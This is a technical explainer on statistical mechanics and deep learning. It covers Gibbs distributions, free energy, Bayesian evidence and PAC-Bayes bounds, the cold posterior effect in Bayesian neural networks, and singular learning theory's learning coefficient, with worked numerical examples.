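# Statistical mechanics and deep learning: free energy, entropy and the counting of solutions

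## The physics vocabulary and what it stands for in a network

Physicists use statistical mechanics to derive the bulk properties of matter, such as pressure or magnetisation, from probabilities over the arrangements of its particles. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, too many to follow one by one, so physicists give each possible arrangement a probability that depends only on its energy and the temperature. Since the 1980s, researchers have applied the same mathematics to artificial neural networks. The network's adjustable numbers take the place of the particles, and its error on the training data takes the place of the energy. Researchers hope this will explain why trained networks work on data they were not trained on, and why training finds good settings at all.

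### Weights, loss and prior

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output by passing it through layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The matrix entries and constants are the network's weights. We write w for the list of all the weights and N for its length.

Training chooses w using n examples with known correct outputs. A loss function measures the error on one example, for instance as the squared difference between the network's output and the correct one, or as minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. The average over the n examples is the training loss L(w). *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning* (Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with the test error, which is the same average taken over all the input-output pairs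 the data source could produce. Users care about the test error, but nobody can compute it exactly because nobody has the full distribution of real images or sentences. A network generalises when its test error is low as well as its training loss. Most training starts from random weights and takes many small steps down the slope of the training loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that slope at each step from a small random batch of examples.

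The physics also needs a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over weights that does not depend on the data. Practitioners often leave it implicit. It may express a Bayesian statistician's beliefs, or it may simply be the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn. The prior defines volume in weight space, where the "prior volume" of a region is the probability that a random draw from φ lands in it.

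### Energy, temperature and the Gibbs distribution

A complete setting of the weights corresponds to a microscopic state, which in a gas is the position and velocity of every molecule. The energy of a setting w is the training loss summed over the examples, E(w) = nL(w). The examples stay fixed while the weights vary, much as impurities in a solid stay fixed while its atoms' magnetic moments fluctuate. Physicists call such fixed randomness quenched disorder.

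The Gibbs distribution gives each weight setting the probability density

p(w) = φ(w) exp(−βE(w)) / Z(β), where Z(β) = ∫ φ(w) exp(−βE(w)) dw.

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly low energy raises the probability of a weight setting. If two settings have equal prior density and their energies differ by 5, the higher-energy one is 1/148 as probable as the other at β = 1, and 61 per cent as probable at β = 0.1. At β = 0 the loss has no effect and the distribution is the prior. As β grows without limit, the probability concentrates on the weights with the lowest training loss, which corresponds to training all the way to the minimum.

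The partition function Z makes the probabilities add up to one, but most quantities of interest about the distribution can also be derived from it. The mean energy is −d log Z/dβ, and the variance of the energy is d² log Z/dβ². *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) also obtains the test error from log Z, using a standard method that adds the test error to the energy with a small coefficient h, computes log Z, and differentiates with respect to h at h = 0.

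The free energy is F = −log Z, with natural logarithms, so a low free energy means a large Z. Physicists usually also divide by β, and *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited* (Biehl, 2021) uses this form, F = −(1/β) log Z. The two versions agree at β = 1. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) takes the average loss as the energy and the number of examples, n, as the inverse temperature, which makes the free energy −(1/n) log Z. The exponent is nL(w) in either convention, so the probabilities do not change, but the quoted temperatures can differ by a factor of n.

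| Physics term | Symbol | Meaning in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopic state | w | One complete setting of the weights |
| Energy | E(w) = nL(w) | Training loss summed over the examples |
| Quenched disorder | | The training examples |
| Inverse temperature | β | How strongly low loss counts |
| Gibbs distribution | p(w) | Prior times exp(−βE), normalised |
| Partition function | Z(β) | Integral of prior times exp(−βE) |
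| Free energy | F = −log Z | Low when good fits take up much prior volume |
| Density of states | g(E) | Prior volume per unit of energy |
| Entropy | S(E) = log g(E) | Logarithm of that volume |
| Load | α = n/N | Examples per weight |

When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, exp(−E(w)) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the correct training outputs. The Gibbs formula at β = 1 is then Bayes' rule, with p(w) as the posterior and Z as the evidence, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Other losses can be interpreted the same way with a suitable noise model. *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990) derived the Gibbs distribution by requiring that minimising the error be equivalent to maximising a likelihood. For example, if the energy counts wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, the matching likelihood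 assumes that noise flips each label with probability 1/(1 + exp β). An inverse temperature of 2 then corresponds to about 12 per cent of labels being wrong.

### Counting weight settings by their loss

For a network with a million weights, Z is an integral over a million dimensions. Sorting the weight settings by energy reduces it to an integral over one. The density of states g(E) is the prior volume of weight settings per unit of energy, or formally

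g(E) = ∫ φ(w) δ(E(w) − E) dw,

where the delta function picks out the settings whose energy is E. All of these share the same factor exp(−βE), so it makes no difference whether one multiplies first and adds afterwards or the other way round:

Z(β) = ∫ g(E) exp(−βE) dE = ∫ exp(S(E) − βE) dE.

Energy and entropy have opposing effects in the last exponent. Raising the energy by a small amount dE multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(−β dE) and the volume of available settings by exp(S′(E) dE), where S′ is the slope of the entropy curve. Most of the probability lies near the energy where these two factors cancel, S′(E) = β, provided the entropy curve bends downwards there. This energy also minimizes βE − S(E). A low free energy can therefore come from a few weight settings that fit very well or from a great many that fit moderately well.

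The entropy can be worked out by hand when the labels are coin flips. Each weight setting gets about half of the n labels wrong, with variance n/4, so near its peak the entropy is S(E) ≈ −2(E − n/2)²/n plus a constant. Setting the slope equal to β gives E = n/2 − βn/4. The typical network therefore gets half the examples wrong at β = 0 and 40 per cent wrong at β = 0.4. The Gibbs distribution does not favour a lower error at that temperature because too few weight settings achieve it. The parabola is a poor approximation far from the peak, where there can be no weight settings at all.

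*Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) measures whole curves of this kind for small networks with weights restricted to +1 and −1, so that entropy is the logarithm of a count. A single-layer network with 100 such weights has 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, and checking them all at one per nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years. On two equally common classes of handwritten digits, most settings mislabel about half the images. With C classes, the entropy curve peaks at the error rate of random guessing, 1 − 1/C.

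Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, studied an even smaller case, the exclusive-or function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Its truth table has four rows. With one hidden neuron, the density is zero at zero loss because no weight setting computes the function. With two hidden neurons and nine weights in all, solutions exist. The entropy is largest near an average loss of 0.5, which corresponds to getting two of the four rows wrong, and there are six ways to do that. They also found smaller peaks at 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and surprisingly little volume in between.

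### Two regions of weight space

Suppose only two regions of weight space matter. Region A has a loss of 0.10 per example and a log prior volume, log V, of −60. Region B fits slightly worse, with a loss of 0.12 per example, but its log volume is −50, so its volume is exp(10), or about 22,000, times as large. At β = 1, each region contributes V exp(−nL) to the partition function, where n is the number of examples and L is the loss per example. The negative logarithm of this contribution is the region's free energy, nL − log V.

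| Examples n | Region A | Region B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 + 60 = 70 | 12 + 50 = 62 | about 3,000 to 1 for B |
| 500 | 50 + 60 = 110 | 60 + 50 = 110 | even |
| 1000 | 100 + 60 = 160 | 120 + 50 = 170 | about 22,000 to 1 for A |

With 100 examples, nearly all the probability is in the larger, worse-fitting region. Each additional example adds 0.02 to A's advantage in fit, so at 500 examples the advantage reaches 10 and cancels the difference in log volume. *A Bayesian interpretation of abrupt phase transitions* (2014) describes phase changes in matter the same way, with the transition occurring where the evidence exactly cancels the initial preference for one phase over the other.

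The switch is fairly gradual here. Region A has 5 per cent of the probability at about n = 353 and 95 per cent at about n = 647. If both gaps were ten times larger, 0.2 in loss and 100 in log volume, the crossing would stay at 500, but the same change would happen between about 485 and 515. Raising the temperature has the same effect as reducing the amount of data, because the probabilities depend on β and n only through their product βn. With n fixed at 1000, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 makes the two regions equally probable again.

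The example leaves out the fluctuation of real training losses from one dataset to another. It also holds log V constant, although in a smooth landscape the part of a region that fits well enough to count shrinks as n grows.

### Drawing weights from a Gibbs distribution

The Metropolis method samples from a Gibbs distribution without requiring the value of Z, because it uses only ratios of probabilities, from which Z cancels. It starts from some w and repeatedly proposes a small random change, such as flipping the signs of a few binary weights. With a uniform prior, a change that lowers the energy is always accepted, and one that raises it by ΔE is accepted with probability exp(−βΔE). If the change is rejected, w stays the same. Any other prior multiplies the factor by the ratio of the two prior densities. At β = 1, a move that adds 2 to the energy is accepted about 14 per cent of the time.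 Once the visits follow the Gibbs distribution, moves between any two settings are equally frequent in both directions, so the distribution persists. Reaching this equilibrium can still take impossibly long if high-loss barriers separate the low-loss regions.

A variant, the Wang–Landau algorithm, measures the density of states, g(E). It replaces the Gibbs factor with 1/g(E), using a running estimate of g, and raises the estimate at each energy it visits, which makes the walk less likely to return there. When the walk spends equal time at all energies, the estimate is accurate to within the size of these increases, and the procedure repeats with smaller ones. Mele and colleagues used this method to obtain their curves. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended it to networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights and sorted the weight settings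 jointly by training and test accuracy.

Continuous weights can be sampled with Langevin dynamics, a method closer to ordinary training. It takes a small step of size ε down the slope of the energy, then adds independent Gaussian noise of variance 2ε/β to every weight. This is gradient descent with added noise, and if the steps are small enough, the weights eventually sample the Gibbs distribution. A Gaussian prior adds a pull towards zero, which practitioners call weight decay. The noise must have the same strength in every direction and at every point, and Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, stress that the experimenter adds it deliberately. The noise from SGD's random batches has a different structure.

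### The limit of many variables

Physicists nearly always let the number of variables N go to infinity, because sums over states then become simple. If energy and entropy both grow in proportion to N, as E = Ne and S = Ns, the exponent in the integral for Z is also proportional to N. Biehl shows that −log Z/N then tends to the smallest value of βe − s(e). With a million weights, an energy at which βe − s(e) is 0.001 above its minimum is less likely than the energy at the minimum by a factor of exp(1000). Practically every draw from the distribution therefore has nearly the same energy per weight, and a gradual change like the one in the two-region example sharpens into a true phase transition. For learning problems, theorists let n grow in proportion to N, keeping the load α fixed. In many solvable models, log Z per weight is then the same for almost every dataset, so its average over datasets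 describes the typical one.

### From Hopfield to deep networks

Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, date the modern subject to 1982, when John Hopfield proposed a model of memory in which the neurons are the microscopic state, the connections are fixed and stored patterns have low energy. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner instead fixed the patterns, treated the connection weights as the state, and computed the volume of weights that could store the patterns. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, then treated stochastic training as producing a Gibbs distribution of networks at some temperature, and asked how well such networks generalise. Deep learning revived this line of research. The survey by Bahri and colleagues covers static landscapes and signals in untrained networks, while Huang and Deng, six years later, say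 more about the dynamics of training.

### Identities, solvable models and comparisons

The literature uses this vocabulary in three ways that call for different kinds of support. Some statements are identities. For example, Z at β = 1 equals the Bayesian evidence for any network and any dataset, as long as the loss is a negative log-likelihood. This follows from the definitions and isn't specific to neural networks. *Partition function approach to non-Gaussian likelihoods* (2024) uses it to estimate the density of matter in the universe and a property of dark energy. The identity needs no experiment to support it, but it does not show whether SGD ends up anywhere near the posterior.

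Other statements are exact results about a solvable model, usually a network of one or two layers with random inputs, in the limit of infinite size. Theorists first derived many of them with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered magnets. Proofs have since followed in important cases. Gabrié and colleagues cite one from 2018 for the perceptron, the single-layer classifier, in a setting where one perceptron labels the data and a student knows the statistics of those labels. Such a proof doesn't establish how closely the model resembles networks used in practice, and changing only the data can change the result. Mele and colleagues found a bell-shaped density of states for a perceptron on random inputs, but on images of handwritten zeros and ones the density fell almost linearly from its peak.

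The other physics terms are loose comparisons. Huang and Deng's dictionary pairs SGD noise with temperature and flat regions of the loss landscape with high entropy, but they caution that the loss is not strictly a physical energy function. Leen and Moody (1992) had already shown that the long-run distributions of stochastic learning algorithms are not in general Gibbs distributions of the loss.

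The exclusive-or study uses some physics terms exactly and others by analogy. Its entropy curve is the logarithm of a measured density. Yang and colleagues also describe learning as annealing, the slow cooling of a material through successive phases, and suggest that dips in the curve act as barriers that slow training. The measured curve cannot establish this, because gradient descent does not visit weights in Gibbs proportions. Their own test gave the suggestion only weak support. The dips faded as they added hidden neurons, but a network with 18 of them got through the early part of training no faster than one with two.

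## The Bayesian free energy and its penalty for complexity

With a negative log-likelihood loss and β = 1, the partition function is the Bayesian evidence. Written out for n examples, it is

Z = ∫ φ(w) p(y₁ | x₁, w) ⋯ p(yₙ | xₙ, w) dw = p(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ).

The free energy F = −log Z is therefore minus the log evidence, which Bayesian statisticians use to compare models. If two models were equally probable before the data arrived and one has a free energy lower by 3, that model is exp(3), or about 20, times as probable as the other after the data arrive.

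The free energy can be computed exactly for two simple models of a coin. Model A has no adjustable weights and gives every flip probability 1/2, so any sequence of 100 flips has F = 100 log 2 = 69.31. Model B has one weight, the probability of heads, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Its evidence for a sequence with k heads in n flips is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. With 70 heads, B's free energy is 63.26, which makes B about 430 times as probable as A. With 50 heads, it is 71.40, which makes A about 8 times as probable as B. B's best fit is never worse than A's, because B can represent a fair coin, but its evidence is an average over all possible weights, including those that fit the data badly.

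### The Laplace approximation

For most models nobody can do the integral exactly. A standard approximation applies when the average loss L has a single minimum ŵ and curves upwards from it in every direction. The slope at ŵ is zero, so nearby the loss is roughly quadratic:

nL(w) ≈ nL(ŵ) + (n/2)(w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ).

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at ŵ. With many examples, exp(−nL) is negligible except very close to ŵ, where the prior barely changes, so φ(ŵ) comes out of the integral as a constant. The remaining integral is a Gaussian one over the N weights and equals (2π/n)^(N/2) (det H)^(−1/2). Taking minus the logarithm gives

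F ≈ nL(ŵ) + (N/2) log n + ½ log det H − (N/2) log 2π − log φ(ŵ).

Only the first two terms grow with n. Statisticians usually write the second as (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters. For the coin with 50 heads in 100 flips, H is 4 and the formula gives 71.39, while the exact value is 71.40.

The (N/2) log n term is minus the logarithm of a volume that shrinks as n grows. Each extra unit of energy divides a weight setting's probability by e, so the settings that matter are those whose average loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. Along a direction with curvature h, this region has a width proportional to 1/√(nh). Its volume across N directions is therefore proportional to n^(−N/2), which contributes (N/2) log n to F. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) gives the same rule in terms of loss, with the volume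 where excess loss is below c proportional to c^(N/2) when the Hessian has full rank. With 10 weights, going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 shrinks the volume by a factor of 100,000 and adds 11.5 to F.

David MacKay, who brought this reasoning to neural networks in the early 1990s, used the term "Occam factor" for the fraction of the prior volume that remains plausible given the data. For the coin, this fraction is about 0.125 after 100 flips, and −log 0.125 is the 2.08 by which B's free energy exceeds A's. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, keeps only the two terms that grow with the amount of data and doubles them. It needs no prior or Hessian, but the terms it drops are sums over all the weights and can be large when N is large. The derivation also fails for neural networks, because their loss is flat in many directions, so H has no inverse.

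### The growth of free energy as a learning curve

Adding one example multiplies the integrand of Z by one more factor. Dividing the new partition function by the old one gives

Zₙ₊₁/Zₙ = ∫ p(yₙ₊₁ | xₙ₊₁, w) p(w | first n examples) dw.

This is the probability that the Bayesian prediction gives to the next output, where the Bayesian prediction averages the outputs of all networks in proportion to their posterior probability. Therefore

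Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ = −log p(yₙ₊₁ | xₙ₊₁, first n examples),

which is the loss of that prediction on an example outside the training set. Since F is zero with no data, Fₙ is the total loss from predicting the examples one at a time, each from those before it. For model B, the prediction after 70 heads in 100 flips is 71/102, or about 0.70, and another head would add 0.36 to F. Adding up such losses over the whole sequence gives 63.26 in whatever order the flips came.

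Averaged over datasets, the increment is the expected test loss of the Bayesian prediction after n examples, so the slope of the average F against n is a learning curve. In the Laplace case, the average F grows as nL₀ + (N/2) log n, where L₀ is the lowest test loss any weight setting can reach. Its slope is L₀ + N/(2n). With ten weights, the loss exceeds L₀ by 0.05 at 100 examples and by 0.005 at 1,000.

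The total free energy and its slope can rank models differently. A model with a poor prior may predict the first few hundred examples badly and the rest very well, but its free energy still includes the early losses. The increment of F equals the loss of a prediction only when β = 1.

### The variational form

F is also the solution of a minimisation problem. Take any distribution q over weights and define

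G(q) = β⟨E⟩_q + KL(q‖φ).

The first term is the average energy under q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, the average over q of log(q(w)/φ(w)), which is zero when q equals φ and positive otherwise. Writing the Gibbs distribution as p = φ exp(−βE)/Z and substituting for φ gives

G(q) = F + KL(q‖p).

The last divergence is zero only when q = p, so the Gibbs distribution minimises G, and the minimum is F. If q is the prior restricted to a region of prior volume V, its divergence from the prior is −log V, and G is −log V plus β times the mean energy. This is the same trade-off between low energy and large volume that decided between regions A and B in the earlier example.

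When the exact posterior cannot be computed, practitioners choose a simpler family of distributions, often with an independent Gaussian for each weight, and minimise G within it. The minimum is an upper bound on F, and the gap is the divergence between the best member of the family and the true posterior.

### Description length

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp gave G a second meaning in 1993. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, and the sender must transmit the labels. The sender can first transmit a network's weights, then the labels in a code based on the network's predictions. In this code, a label with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A better fit shortens the code for the labels, but very precise weights take many bits to transmit.

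The sender can save bits by drawing the weights at random from q, using the bits of another message as the source of randomness. After decoding the labels, the receiver can repeat the training, reconstruct q and recover the other message from the choice of weights. Subtracting these recovered bits leaves a net length of KL(q‖φ) for the weights. At β = 1 the whole message has expected length G(q), or G(q)/log 2 in bits, and the minimum over q is F. For the 70 heads, F is 91.3 bits, compared with 100 for sending the flips directly. About 2.4 of the 91.3 bits are for the weight.

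Scherlis and Belrose apply the formula to a q spread evenly over a neighbourhood of one trained network. Under a uniform prior, the description length of the weights is the logarithm of the ratio of the prior's total volume to the neighbourhood's volume. A network that tolerates large changes to its weights has a short description, because the sender can specify the weights coarsely.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

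PAC-Bayes bounds limit the test error even when the prior is wrong, which neither the evidence nor the code length does. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the bounds hold for all but a small fraction δ of possible training sets, whatever the true rule. They require that the examples be independent draws from one distribution, that the prior not depend on those examples, and that the loss lie between 0 and 1, as an error rate does.

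Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use the following version. Let R̂(q) be the average training error of networks drawn from q and R(q) their average test error. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every q and every γ > 0 at once,

R(q) ≤ [1 − exp(−γR̂(q) − (KL(q‖φ) + log((2 + √(2n))/δ))/n)] / (1 − exp(−γ)).

For a fixed γ, the right-hand side is smallest when γnR̂(q) + KL(q‖φ) is smallest. This sum is G again, with nR̂ as the energy and γ as the inverse temperature, so a Gibbs distribution gives the tightest bound. This distribution differs from the ordinary Bayesian posterior because its energy is the number of errors and γ need not be 1.

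To cover a single network, q must put all its probability on one weight setting. The divergence is then −log φ(w), which is infinite for continuous weights but finite if each weight takes one of a limited set of values. With a prior that favours short codes, the divergence is roughly the length of the compressed weights in bits times log 2. In one configuration, Lamb and colleagues adapt an eight-billion-weight safety classifier by training one number per layer. They store the 32 numbers at two bits each with a shared 16-bit scale, which takes 80 bits. Marking where the code ends brings the total to 91 bits, a divergence of 63. If such a classifier made 10 per cent errors on 10,000 training examples, the bound with δ = 0.05 would put its test error below 14 per cent. Encoding a million weights at 16 bits each would instead give a divergence of 11 million and a bound that researchers call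 vacuous, because it guarantees only that the error is below 100 per cent.

For a long time, nearly all bounds for neural networks were vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes how Dziugaite and Roy obtained a useful one in 2017 by choosing q to minimise the bound. Their result was for a three-layer network with random weights, applied to handwritten digits. Later work obtained a useful bound for the language model LLaMA 2, but only for a version with weights rounded to two bits. A bound for the rounded or randomised network need not hold for the original.

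The 2026 results are much closer to measured performance. Lamb and colleagues report non-vacuous and often tight bounds across five safety classifiers and four benchmarks, and they found that the complexity of the update mattered more than the size of the base model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied billion-parameter models trained on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Their bound depends only on the final weights, not on how training found them, so they first trained a large update and then trained a tiny one to imitate it. The tiny update kept 84 to 97 per cent of the performance and was on average 14,796 times more compressible. Their bounds guarantee accuracy that is 9 to 51 per cent above the base model's and within 6 to 11 per cent of the fine-tuned model's.

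In both cases the code describes only a small change to a frozen model. The billions of weights learned in earlier training belong to the prior and add nothing to the code length. The bounds therefore explain why fine-tuning a capable base model generalises, but not why the base model itself does.

### The cold posterior effect

The identities above hold for any data, but they imply that the β = 1 posterior is the best predictor only on average over data generated from the prior and likelihood. Whether it predicts well for a real network on real images must be tested empirically, and the first careful test gave discouraging results.

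Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used Langevin dynamics with momentum to sample the posterior of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They used a standard Gaussian prior and averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks. At temperature T = 1, the averaged predictions were correct for 88.2 per cent of test images, compared with 92.22 per cent for a single network trained with SGD. Cooling the posterior below T = 1/10 improved the predictions markedly, and even at T = 0.0001 they were more accurate than both the T = 1 average and the SGD network. A text classifier for film reviews performed best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

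The temperature T used by Wenzel and colleagues is not quite the reciprocal of β, because they raised the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power 1/T, whereas β multiplies only the energy. With a Gaussian prior, T = 0.1 corresponds to setting β = 10 and dividing the prior's variance by ten. They also noted that users of variational methods had long multiplied the divergence term by a factor well below 1, which is equivalent to raising β alone.

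They then looked for the cause. On artificial data drawn from the model's own prior, T = 1 was best, as theory requires, and their sampler gave results that agreed with those of a more exact one. Changing the batch size or the prior's variance did not remove the effect. They suspected the prior, because a network drawn from it typically assigned nearly all the photographs to the same few classes.

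Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, found another cause. Wenzel and colleagues had used data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the training images. Izmailov and colleagues reran the original code with and without it, under two ways of normalising the signals between layers:

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
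|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46% | 91.12% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47% | 89.63% |
| Batch | No | 86.93% | 85.20% |
| Filter response | No | 84.27% | 80.84% |

Cooling the posterior helped only when the training data were augmented. They also sampled the posterior without augmentation, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a far more accurate method, on 512 specialised processors. At T = 1 the averaged predictions beat both SGD and ensembles of separately trained networks, and on the film reviews T = 1 gave higher accuracy and likelihood than any other temperature they tried. Individual networks drawn from the posterior performed worse than networks trained with SGD, so the gain came from averaging.

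In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, Kapoor and Maddox (2022) trace the connection to the likelihood. The usual implementation averages the log-likelihood over an image's altered copies and counts the result as one example. This softens the likelihood, so the posterior treats the labels as noisier than they are and underfits. Cooling the posterior counteracts this by sharpening the likelihood.

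*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of these three factors alone, so augmentation is not the only cause. Curation matters because benchmark builders tend to keep images on which several labellers agree, so the labels contain less noise than an ordinary classification likelihood allows for. Wenzel and colleagues had found that, even without augmentation, cooling raised accuracy slightly, from 87.1 to 87.8 per cent, but did not improve the loss.

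*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the cold posterior effect only when the T = 1 posterior underfits, and that a cold posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different prior and likelihood. Raising the class probabilities to the power 1/T makes their sum, c(x, w), less than 1. Dividing them by c restores a valid likelihood, and multiplying the prior by c for each training image keeps the posterior unchanged. With two classes and T = 0.5, c is 0.5 for a network that gives each class a probability of 0.5, and 0.98 for one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The new prior thus strongly favours networks that are confident on the training images. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, tested a prior of this general kind and nearly matched the performance of a cold posterior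 while keeping T = 1.

Approximate inference can create the effect even when the model is right. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear regression when q treats the weights as independent. Suppose two inputs are always equal, so that predictions depend only on the sum of their weights. Plentiful data fix the sum precisely but not the difference. Independent Gaussians cannot represent the resulting correlation between the weights, and the q that minimises G gives the sum nearly twice its true variance. Cooling corrects this excess for inputs like the training data. For unfamiliar inputs, q can instead underestimate the variance, and a temperature above 1 then works better.

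*Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), which advocates posterior sampling for neural networks, attributes much of the effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood rather than to a flaw in the posterior. The evidence on image classifiers supports this, but there are exceptions. Izmailov and colleagues found that their T = 1 average did worse than a single SGD network on heavily corrupted photographs, and cooling closed the gap in a smaller test on noisy digits. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that colder posteriors also perform better in deep Q-learning, where an agent learns to play simple video games by estimating the value of each action. The agent starts with very little data, so the prior has more influence on what it learns.

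## Why neural networks pay a smaller penalty than their parameter count

The penalty of (N/2) log n is derived by assuming that the loss has a single minimum and rises from it in every direction. Neural networks violate this assumption because many different weight settings compute the same function. The smallest example is a chain of two weights, a and b, whose output for an input x is abx. Doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. If the correct output is x, the loss is at its minimum everywhere on the curve ab = 1, so the data determine the product ab but not the two weights separately.

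Larger networks have many such freedoms. Most use neurons like the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, changes the weights but not the network's output. Linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers, have even more freedom. One with 10 inputs, 7 hidden neurons and a single output has 77 weights, but with plentiful data the loss curves upwards in only 10 directions at its minimum and is flat in the other 67.

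Each flat direction gives the Hessian H an eigenvalue of zero, so det H is zero and the ½ log det H term in the Laplace approximation is minus infinity. Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Hessian of the test loss is positive definite. Otherwise, they call it singular. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed from about 2000, gives the free energy of both kinds of model.

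### Energy, entropy and the Hessian

Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, wanted to know why SGD finds solutions that generalise when it almost certainly misses the lowest training loss. They let n and N grow together at a fixed load α = n/N and applied the Laplace approximation around each minimum. A minimum then contributes exp(−nf) to the posterior, where

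f = u + (h − s)/α.

Here u is the average training loss at the minimum, h is a penalty per weight from a Gaussian prior, and s = −(1/2N) Σ log μᵢ, where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. The quantity s acts as an entropy because wide minima have small eigenvalues, and 1/α acts as a temperature. With few examples per weight, a wide minimum can outweigh a narrow one that fits better.

They tested this on a network of 1,320 weights that distinguished aeroplanes from cars in tiny images. It had only 500 training images, so every run fitted them perfectly and the solutions differed only in s. Over 50 runs, SGD reached solutions with higher s than both plain gradient descent and gradient descent with added noise that matched SGD's in size but lacked its correlations. Solutions with higher s tended to have lower test error.

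The logarithm of a zero eigenvalue is minus infinity. To get a finite s, Zhang and colleagues discarded every eigenvalue smaller than the magnitude of the most negative one, which they took as a measure of numerical error. They acknowledged that the assumption of non-zero eigenvalues often fails in deep networks and that a full analysis would need the volume of each basin. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, object that this procedure misuses the Laplace approximation and leaves the argument without theoretical justification. Letting N grow with n is a further problem, because the usual proof that the approximation becomes accurate assumes N is fixed.

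The two-weight chain illustrates the error. On the curve ab = 1, the one non-zero eigenvalue is proportional to a² + b². That sum is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 100 at a = 10, b = 0.1, so the truncated entropy differs between two networks that compute the same function. Zhang and colleagues derived this dependence themselves. They explained the correlation with test error by noting that gradient descent keeps the layers balanced if they start balanced, and the correlation did weaken when they started from unbalanced weights. Energy and entropy still compete, because that follows from the Gibbs distribution, but the Hessian determinant is the wrong measure of the entropy.

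### The learning coefficient

The volume of good weight settings can be defined without any reference to curvature. Let K(w) be the excess test loss, the test loss at w minus the lowest value any weight setting reaches, and let V(ε) be the prior volume of the settings with K(w) < ε. In a regular model V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^(N/2). Watanabe showed that in general, as ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

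The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a whole number, usually 1. When m = 1, halving the tolerated excess loss divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying the weights takes λ more bits. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the same definition to a small neighbourhood of one solution, which gives that solution's local learning coefficient (LLC). A smooth, invertible change of variables leaves λ unchanged. The solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) of the two-weight chain both have an LLC of 1/2.

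Two cases are simple enough to work by hand, with each weight uniform between −1 and 1. The first is K = w². The excess loss is below ε when |w| < √ε, which holds on a fraction √ε of the interval, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1, as for any regular model with one weight.

The second is K = a²b², the excess loss of the two-weight chain when the correct output is always zero. The condition is now |ab| < s, with s = √ε. By symmetry it is enough to look at positive a and b. If a is below s, every b qualifies, which gives an area of s. If a is larger, b must be below s/a. The total is

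V(ε) = s + ∫ₛ¹ (s/a) da = s + s log(1/s) = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

So λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas half the parameter count is 1. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the volume is 0.0079, about 10,000 times the volume for K = a² + b², a regular model with two weights.

The solutions of a²b² = 0 form a cross. Along each arm, one weight is free and the data fix the other at zero, which gives the exponent of 1/2. The strip of nearly perfect settings widens towards the centre, where the arms meet, and this adds the logarithm.

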